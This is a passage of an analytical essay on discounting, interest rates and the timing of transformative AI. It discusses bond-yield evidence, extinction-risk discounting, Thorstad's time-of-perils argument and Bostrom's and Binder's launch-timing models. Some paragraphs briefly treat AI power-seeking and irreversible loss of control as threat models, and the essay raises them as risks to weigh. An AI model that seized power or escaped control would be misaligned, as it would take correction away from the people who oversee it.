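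In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI. If investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high, whether they expected it to bring abundance or extinction. Rates were low, so either investors were right and transformative AI was decades away, or they were badly underestimating the chance that it would arrive soon, and anyone who recognized the mistake could bet against them.

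*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a fuller account, with numbers, of how growth affects interest rates. With 1% impatience and η = 1, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. Share prices are much harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, and even a boom could lower their price, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

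Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly, and forecasts covering up to 89 countries. Where expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, a jump to 30% growth would still add around 15 points to real rates. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in real rate changes.

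### What rates show now

In May 2023, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited low rates as evidence against AGI within 20 years. That evidence has weakened as yields have risen. On 23 November 2026, the 30-year real yield was 3.19%, and the 10-year real yield was 2.78%, about a point higher than a year earlier, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). On 19 November, the US Treasury sold 10-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, which *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports was the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

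In March, when the 30-year yield was 2.75%, Halperin said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they expected 30% growth. He is right about investors who are confident of a boom, but his point does not apply in the same way to investors who think a boom is merely possible, for the reason Weitzman gave.

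A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth less to an investor who thinks she may by then be dead or too rich to need the money. If the payment would be worthless to her in either case, and she gives the two outcomes a combined 10% chance, the bond loses 10% of its value to her. Spread over 30 years, that loss raises the yield by only 0.35 percentage points, and even a 50% chance raises it by only 2.3 points. If investors had gone from ignoring such outcomes to giving them a 38% chance, that would be enough to produce the whole rise in the 30-year yield since May 2023.

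Shorter-term bonds provide a tighter test. If real rates would otherwise be zero, a 10-year yield of 2.78% implies at most a 24% chance of extinction or unlimited wealth within ten years. In March, Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would outperform top human experts by January 2037 at 76%. If investors shared that forecast and thought that either outcome would follow immediately, the 10-year yield would be about 14%. Investors clearly do not believe both the forecast and the immediate effect. They could still share his dates if they expect the economy to change slowly afterwards, as Kapoor and colleagues do.

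AI is also only one possible cause of the recent rise in yields. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, and roughly 70% of that fifth to hopes of faster growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. Growth hopes would therefore account for about 14% of the rise. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) argues that the data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the US budget deficit. And the 10-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, when hardly any investors can have been thinking about superintelligence.

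### Could AI lower interest rates instead?

Several economists doubt even the direction of the effect. Chow and colleagues themselves acknowledge that people save more when they are unsure how rich they will be. In a standard model, this saving lowers the rate by ½η² times the variance of growth. With η = 2, average growth of 5% adds 10 points to the rate, but if the standard deviation of growth is 20 points, uncertainty subtracts 8. An AI transition that might enrich or ruin people could therefore leave rates about where they are.

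Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. This could matter if AI makes new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, instead of more of the old ones. A dollar in 2050 might then be worth more to its owner than a dollar today, giving her a reason to save. The same would hold if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours', since a boom for everyone would leave them no more satisfied. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions, but neither affects the argument about extinction.

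Ordinary households may also not think this far ahead. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, doubts that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves. Chow and colleagues reply that rates will still move if professional investors think ahead.

The most serious objection is that the people who buy safe bonds may not share in the growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI takes over most human labour and wealth shifts towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose choices set the price of safe bonds then expect to consume less, even as the economy booms, so they save more. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Jefferson,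 the vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, makes a milder version of the point in *Navigating Economic Shocks* (2026). Jefferson expects faster productivity growth to push rates up, but says greater inequality could push them down, because people with high incomes save more.

Some evidence supports Maresca. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus brought forward their predicted dates for general AI, while yields barely changed around the other 13.

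In the simplest model, each release would have had to cut investors' forecasts of annual growth by about 0.05 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Good news about AI progress seems unlikely to have done either. Andrews and Farboodi set out other explanations, including Maresca's. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests another, that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the same releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign that it did.

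The study covers only thirty releases, and removing certain pairs or trios makes the result statistically insignificant. It also ends before the large rise in real yields during 2026. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who treats low rates as proof that investors expect AI to arrive late. If news of faster AI progress lowers yields, the low rates of 2023 were only weak evidence of a late arrival, and the high rates of 2026 are only weak evidence of an early one.

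Other signs of what people expect also conflict. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and may spend about twice that in 2026. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Yet nearly 60% of economists in a February 2026 poll expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy (Robeco, *Divergent*, 2026).

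A government should not simply use bond market rates as its discount rate. Market rates partly reflect living people's impatience, which is no reason to care less about their descendants. They may also reflect fear of dying. If fear of an AI catastrophe added two percentage points to the 30-year rate, a government that used the market rate would value benefits 30 years away at 45% less, including the benefits of preventing the catastrophe.

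## Discounting for the risk of extinction

The chance of human extinction is a reason for a government to discount benefits to later generations, though investors' fear of dying is not. A sea wall that protects people in 2150 does no good if humanity has died out by 2100, so it is worth somewhat less today than if we were sure that people would be living behind it. Someone who agrees with Ramsey that the date of a benefit has no importance in itself can accept this discount, because it only multiplies the benefit's full value by the probability that someone will be alive to receive it.

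### The survival curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, pictures the future as a curve, v(t), showing how much value humanity produces in each year t. If we knew when humanity would end, the value of its future would be the area under the curve up to that date. Ord mostly works with futures of known length, but notes that uncertainty about the length has an effect similar to discounting. To include that uncertainty, we multiply each year's value by S(t), the probability that humanity still exists in that year:

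expected value = ∫₀^∞ S(t) v(t) dt.

S(t) is called the survival curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, calculate it by adding up h, the yearly hazard rate for a catastrophe:

S(t) = e^(−∫₀^t h(s) ds).

At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. A benefit 100 years away therefore loses 9.5% of its value, just as it would with a pure time preference of 0.1% a year.

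Discounting by the survival curve and discounting at a constant rate give different weights when the hazard changes over time. Under Hurry, the survival curve stays at 100% for ten years, drops to 90% when transformative AI arrives, and stays there. A benefit in 2050 therefore has the same weight as one in 2500. A planner who converted the 10% risk into a constant rate over those ten years would get 1.05% a year, and would wrongly give a benefit 100 years away a weight of 35% instead of 90%.

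Uncertainty about the arrival date spreads the drop in the survival curve over many years without making the total drop larger. Suppose AI carries a 10% extinction risk whenever it arrives. Kokotajlo's forecast from March 2026 gives a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, so the curve falls to 97.2% by then. It falls to 93.7% by January 2033 and 92.4% by January 2037, and never goes below 90%.

The formula assumes that we can assign value to particular dates and add it up. Ord points out that this suits the total view and some person-affecting views, but not a view that averages well-being over everyone who ever lives. Using the formula to measure the loss from extinction also assumes that good lives that never happen count as a loss, which many philosophers deny.

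### When the curve cancels out

We can make many comparisons without knowing the survival curve. Suppose a government can build one of two sea walls, each lasting from 2050 to 2150, and one would protect twice as many homes every year. Extinction would make both useless, so the better wall is worth twice as much whatever the risk.

The curve also cancels out if the danger passes before either benefit begins. If transformative AI arrives in ten years with a 10% extinction risk, that risk reduces the value of both a wall needed from 2050 and a forest that matures in 2100 by a tenth. For this reason, Ord sets near-term risk aside when comparing ways to improve the distant future.

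The risk of extinction does not cancel out when we compare two benefits if humanity could go extinct between their dates. A benefit of 100 in 2050 is better in expectation than a benefit of 130 in 2150 if humanity's chance of surviving from 2050 to 2150 is below about 77%.

It also doesn't cancel out if a policy changes the curve itself. Raising the chance of surviving a near-term danger from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80. Ord shows that this is as good as making every future year 1.25% better, however long humanity lasts. But the length of the future matters a great deal if the alternative is a new hospital for people alive today. It also matters when comparing Hurry and Wait. Wait raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, which is worth 5% of the value of whatever future follows, whereas a ten-year delay in medical progress harms living people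 equally whether humanity lasts another thousand years or a million.

### Thorstad's argument

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction, if it lasts, makes reducing that risk less important. People who think the risk is high usually conclude the opposite, that reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

His simplest model assumes that every century of human existence is equally valuable. Let r₀ be the risk of extinction this century and r the risk in each later century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives, counting this one, is

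(1 − r₀) × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = (1 − r₀)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 20% in each later century, humanity can expect to survive 0.8/0.2, or 4, more centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 19% raises that to 4.05, a gain of five years. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century, because our descendants would still face a 20% risk in each century after it.

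Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger only for a weekend and will have a long life if she survives, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on surviving. The second is in danger for a year. She will almost certainly die whatever she does today, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

Now suppose the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this century and stays there. The expected future is 8,000 centuries if this century's risk is 20% and 8,100 if it is 19%. The same one-point cut adds 100 centuries, 2,000 times as much as before.

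Thorstad tests whether other changes to the model could rescue the usual conclusion without such a fall. In one case, the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, and the risk is 20% in each century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value does not grow, reducing the risk by a tenth in every century is worth just five-ninths of a century.

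The case for giving extinction risk overwhelming priority therefore depends on the "time of perils" hypothesis, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now because technology has made humanity powerful before it has become wise, but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. The table shows how many centuries we gain by cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, if the risk in later centuries is 20% until the danger ends.

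| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Greater international unity would help, since a world government would care about everyone's survival, not just that of one country's citizens. But the largest countries already contain a sizeable share of humanity, so Thorstad estimates that uniting them would make survival at most about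 twenty times as important to those in charge, whereas going from a risk of 20% to one of 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold reduction.

Extinction still matters, because cutting this century's risk by one percentage point saves 80 million living people in expectation, however dangerous later centuries are. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce the risk may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. He disputes the further claim that they are astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty.

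His conclusion also depends on being very confident that the danger will last. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% in every later century, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01%. A one-point cut now adds, on average,

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.05 centuries,

about 21 times as much as it would if the danger were sure to last. This is the same effect that Weitzman found with uncertain discount rates, where the lowest rate dominates in the long run. A commenter on the online essay *The discount rate is not zero* applies Weitzman's result to extinction risk and thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching lasting safety. Similarly, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving for a billion years either very high or very low.

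Thorstad could answer that nearly all the value now comes from an unlikely scenario, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their own argument relies on small probabilities in this way. But people insure their houses against risks well below 1%, so a 1% chance of lasting safety is large enough to consider. Thorstad has shown that a high risk does not by itself make prevention astronomically valuable, but to show that prevention has only modest value for later generations, he would also need to rule out lasting safety almost completely.

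### Would transformative AI end the danger?

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. If transformative AI may arrive within decades, this possibility matters most.

In the optimistic case, AI whose goals match ours could protect us from every other danger. The commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* imagines trillions of trustworthy AIs for every human, so that a rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered and have no spare resources to grow with. Rival states could jointly build and inspect AI systems that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, perhaps for billions of years. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. If all this works, the time of perils might last only a few more decades.

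Another commenter doubts that well-behaved AIs could fend off dangerous ones 99.9% of the time, and thinks this threat alone could pose an extinction risk of 1–5% per century. At 1%, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds one century to humanity's expected future. At 5%, it adds a fifth of a century. So even in a fairly safe world, the remaining risk may be too high for the cut to be astronomically valuable.

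Whether AI would prolong the danger depends partly on what causes it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the risk of irreversibly losing control over AI, distinguishes two kinds of hazard. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. State hazard comes from the continued existence of a model of a given capability, and it accumulates every month. A state hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe. By the same calculation, a hazard a hundred times smaller gives an 11% chance over a century.

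Hurry and Wait include only step hazard, since all the danger comes at the moment of arrival. If state hazard continues afterwards, surviving arrival does not end the time of perils. Safety research could lower the state hazard, and its findings would keep protecting people from later AI models. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of research removes.

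Even if AI solved its own safety problem, humanity could still be in danger from something else. *The discount rate is not zero* points out that nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and dangerous AI have all emerged within about a century, and that dangerous technologies keep getting cheaper and easier to obtain. Transformative AI might double the rate of technological progress, which would bring the next such invention sooner. The essay guesses that the long-run risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, which would give humanity about 8,200 more years in expectation. Its author calls the estimate weak, and it depends on a judgement about how unusual the present is.

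Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more hopeful about technology in general. If the danger comes from being at a particular level of technology, staying there makes catastrophe eventually certain, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Moving past that level may reduce the risk. For example, if the hazard at that level is 0.2% a year, the risk is 18% for a society that stays there for a century and about 9.5% for one that passes through in 50 years. Richer societies also have more to lose and can more easily afford safety. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

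The benefit of moving faster is less clear when the danger comes from the act of invention, because making a dangerous invention sooner does not make it safer. Governments also may not spend their new wealth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of technological progress. In that example, humanity has some chance of surviving forever if progress is slow, but none if it is faster. Thorstad makes a related objection to an earlier model of Aschenbrenner's, arguing that because safety benefits every country, each prefers to let the others pay for it.

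Even if the optimistic case is right about extinction, an AI police force that could keep the peace for billions of years could also keep a tyranny in power for that long. The risk of extinction would then be very low, but each later century might have little or even negative value. The value of reducing extinction risk therefore depends on how good those centuries would be.

Thorstad has since questioned whether AI is as dangerous as many people think. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the argument that AIs will try to take over because power is useful for almost any goal. He replies that money is useful for many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. As evidence that AIs can weigh goals similarly, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every human a tumour to speed up cancer research, and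 it refused. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will behave when it has power and a task to finish. But the bank example does show that the usefulness of power is not enough to show that an AI would seize it no matter the harm. If AI risk is lower than many people think, there is less of it to remove, but on Thorstad's own model each percentage point removed is worth more.

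### Why a greater threat could weaken prevention

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model how a risk of extinction affects people's patience. Humanity has a constant chance M of dying out in each period. If it survives, each person has a chance m of dying, regardless of age. In the model, these two risks are the only reasons people have to prefer earlier benefits.

A selfish person multiplies a benefit one period away by (1 − M)(1 − m), the chance that she will be alive to enjoy it, because she does not care whether she dies alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares about her whole family line multiplies the benefit by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, so she multiplies the benefit by just 1 − M.

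With some illustrative annual risks, the discount rates are:

| Annual risk of individual death | Annual risk of extinction | Selfish person's discount rate | Discount rate for a family line of constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

A woman who saves for a house may die before she can buy it, but her daughter can still live there. Extinction would kill the daughter too, so having children does not protect against it. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which births only partly make up for deaths because a child carries half of each parent's genes.

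The result depends on uncertainty about the date of extinction. If everyone knew exactly when humanity would end, that knowledge would not lead them to discount anything that came earlier. Because extinction could come in any year, every later benefit becomes a little less attractive.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a greater risk of extinction will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Neglecting prevention then makes extinction more likely. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI, will succeed. People can then support the measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

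This exception matters because a higher starting risk strengthens the case for permanently removing most of the risk, even though it weakens the case for a small, temporary reduction. Under Thorstad's formula, permanently cutting the risk per century from 10% to 1% raises humanity's expected future from 9 centuries to 99, a gain of 90. If the risk starts at 20%, cutting it to 1% raises the expected future from 4 centuries to 99, a gain of 95.

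The prediction also comes from theory, not from data on how people respond to news about extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. An extra percentage point would hardly be noticeable in people that impatient. Market evidence does not clearly support the prediction either. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term bond yields fell around major AI releases, whereas greater impatience should have raised them.

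Even if people do respond this way, it does not follow that they owe less to future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates what a planner who wanted the best for humanity would do. She would spend heavily to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI, and if she could not remove the risk, she would often prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. She might choose to develop it if well-being rises without limit as people get richer, because a large enough boom could then outweigh the risk, but she would still spend a great deal on safety.

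A government also cannot reduce what it owes by citing a danger it created, and this applies to discounting as well as to rights. Suppose a sea wall costs 50 and would be worth 100 to people in 2150. Under the reckless policy, with its 60% extinction risk, the wall's expected benefit is only 40, so building it seems not to be worthwhile. But the government could have chosen Wait, under which the expected benefit is 95, so the low chance that anyone will need the wall does not excuse the government from building it.

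## Hurrying or waiting: whose interests decide

If making AI safer takes twenty years, humanity can wait, but most eighty-year-olds would die first. The choice between Hurry and Wait therefore depends on whose interests count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for arguing on behalf of humanity's whole future, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he considers only people who already exist. He asks when launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would be best for them. He leaves out future generations on purpose and presents the answer as one part of a fuller view.

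### A gamble that could lengthen lives

Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like dangerous heart surgery, which may kill the patient, who will die of heart disease without it. Everyone now alive will likewise die eventually if nobody builds superintelligence, and about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, which here comes to about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

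(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general condition also allows for quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

The threshold depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

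### How long to wait for safer AI

A patient might also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. Suppose safety researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Bostrom's formula for the best date then amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk (0.105 for 10% a year). With m₀ at 1/40, p* is 18.6%. Above that level, another year of safety work saves more expected years of life than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. If the risk starts at 20%, living people should wait eight months. If it starts at 50%, they should wait 9.4 years.

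Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is 1.7 years if researchers remove 90% of the remaining risk each year, and 3.9 years if they remove 50%. If they remove only 1%, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk so little. At that pace, a long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is extreme. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader who rebuilt the model found that the best wait starting from a 95% risk is about 31 years, rather than the 14 in Bostrom's table.

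Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in stages. The table shows the best waiting time when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each column adds one change to the column before it.

| Risk if launched today | Counting years of life only | With 3% yearly discounting | If life after launch is also twice as good | If people are also averse to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none |
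| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the extra years of life they could gain are centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth 18. If the only alternative is never to launch, discounting lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%. Ramsey's objection to neglecting other people's welfare does not apply here, because this discounting reflects people's impatience about their own lives.

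Better lives after launch favour hurrying. If those lives are good enough, discounting does too, since impatient people want them soon. Risk aversion favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. But the degree of risk aversion Bostrom takes from health economics makes only a modest difference. With all the adjustments, if the initial risk that launching would kill everyone is 20% or more, people should still launch when that risk is roughly one in five.

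### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers will then be able to study the actual system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate jumps to 70% for about four months, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause after AGI becomes available is nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 2.2 years if it starts at 80%.

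Bostrom also considers what living people should do if they could bring AGI forward. In the same scenario, with a 20% initial risk, they should skip the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years. At the rates he assumes, they would launch after 1.3 years at a risk of 10.5%, instead of after 5.8 years at 9.4%. They would get the benefits four and a half years earlier, but the extinction risk would be about one percentage point higher. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, that is a bad trade unless other risks are unusually high.

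Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then slow down before deploying it widely. This depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet seen. It also requires developers to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so a nine-month pause would probably let a rival overtake it.

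A longer pause would need governments, and he lists many ways it could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive research into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. One commenter replies that most of these are failed pauses, and that a successful one would end when people agreed that AI was safe. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks pausing is bad in itself, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail.

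Safety tests make a fixed date less sensible because the results can change the plan, although the tests help only if decision-makers act on the results. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, so the average estimate is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. In the scenario above, testing extends the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because people no longer delay systems that are probably safe.

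Medical progress made without superintelligence would remove much of the reason to hurry. Bostrom calculates that if we became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would be less bad for living people than waiting ten years is now. A commenter objects that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change the answer completely. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a slower pace, but says progress has been slow.

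### Solving Hurry and Wait for living people

Bostrom's model applies directly to the running example. With a yearly risk of death of 1/40, the chance of living another ten years is e^(−10/40), or 78%, and the chance of living another twenty is 61%.

| | Hurry | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive when AI arrives | 78% | 61% |
| Chance that arrival goes well | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of living past arrival | 70% | 58% |
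| Expected years of life before arrival | 8.8 | 15.7 |
| Total expected years if survivors live 40 more years on average | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| Total expected years if survivors live 1,400 more years on average | 990 | 822 |

If L is life expectancy after arrival, Hurry gives 8.8 + 0.70L years and Wait gives 15.7 + 0.58L. Hurry is better when L is above about 55 years. So even if only living people count, the case for Hurry depends on AI bringing a substantial medical advance, not just cheaper goods and better software.

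An average of 55 years can also hide a very unequal result. Suppose 2% of people get treatments that let them live 1,400 years, and everyone else still has 40. The average is then 67 years, which favors Hurry. Yet the other 98% would be better off under Wait, which gives them 38.8 expected years instead of 36.9. A commenter suggests that only billionaires might get the treatments. Bostrom discusses conflicts over the launch date between old and young, and between rich and poor, but sets aside most questions about who would receive the benefits.

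The model also overestimates how many people would die while waiting. Its yearly death risk of 1/40 matches the average of 40 years that people have left, but most deaths come in old age. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, compared with 2.5% in the model. At 0.75% a year, the chance of living past arrival is 83% under Hurry and 82% under Wait. The true gap would be somewhat wider because people alive today will grow older.

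The same correction changes Bostrom's advice about how long to wait. In one of his cases, the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the death rate among people alive today rises to about 0.9% over the next decade, his rule implies launching after roughly ten years, when the risk is about 7%, instead of after eight months. A fairly cautious policy may therefore be best even for living people as a whole.

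It would not be best for every one of them. Someone who is alive in ten years has a 90% chance of surviving arrival under Hurry. Under Wait, she must survive another decade and then face a 5% risk. Wait gives her the better chance if her risk of dying during that decade is below 5.3%, or about 0.54% a year. A healthy 30-year-old's risk is well below that, and an 80-year-old's is well above it.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. One reply is that nobody has a strong claim to more than a normal lifespan. If living past about 70 adds little value, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and waiting looks much better.

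Against this, Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but much weaker evidence that a person's thousandth year would matter as much as her eightieth, which is close to what the simplest model assumes.

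### The same rule applied to humanity

Other writers have asked which date would be best for humanity's survival. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) assumes that humanity faces a background extinction rate λ (lambda) until it launches superintelligence. A successful launch ends all danger, and a failed one causes extinction. If P is the chance that a launch would succeed, waiting is worthwhile as long as P grows by a larger percentage each year than λ. The best moment to launch is when

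(yearly increase in P)/P = λ.

If safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, this means launching when the risk has fallen to

p* = λ/(λ + r).

Bostrom's rule for living people has almost the same form as Binder's. The main difference is that Bostrom's uses a person's yearly risk of death, while Binder's uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes (λ). If λ is 0.1% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should launch when that risk falls to 0.9%, whereas living people should launch at 18.6%. Starting from a 20% risk, humanity would wait 29 years and living people eight months. Much of the disagreement arises because a person's yearly risk of death is far higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction.

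Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In his model, if the background danger never falls towards zero, humanity should eventually launch AI however dangerous it is, because otherwise something else will destroy humanity. He also worries about governments that care mainly about their own survival. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of about 9%. Publishing a safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore prompt that government to launch immediately, when a few more years might have given other countries time to dissuade it.

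*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a simpler test, under which delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined. Binder's condition shows that this comparison is incomplete, because the effect of delay depends on how fast the risk from AI falls in the meantime. If AI carried a 50% risk that no research could reduce, delay would only add exposure to other dangers.

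Hurry carries a 10% risk of extinction from AI. Wait lowers this to 5% by delaying AI for ten years, but exposes humanity to other extinction risks during that decade. If those risks total λ a year, humanity's chance of surviving is 90% under Hurry and 95% × e^(−10λ) under Wait. Wait is better unless λ is above 0.54% a year, the same break-even rate as for an individual. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk over the next century would average only 0.18% a year even if none of it came from AI, so Wait is clearly better for humanity's survival alone.

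A delay also postpones the good that AI might do for future generations. Bostrom considered this cost in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and he now summarises the paper as arguing that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they lower existential risk. If humanity could have a billion good years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of them, the same as the expected loss from one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

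The ten-year delay under Wait is tiny by comparison. Suppose humanity will end at a fixed date, T years after AI arrives under Hurry, and that the years before AI arrives count for nothing. Hurry then gives 0.90T good years in expectation and Wait gives 0.95(T − 10). Wait is better if T is more than 190 years, so preferring it on these grounds doesn't require believing in a future of millions of years.

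### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones treats faster growth as the main benefit of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but could cause extinction in any year. Bostrom reports that the answer is extremely sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

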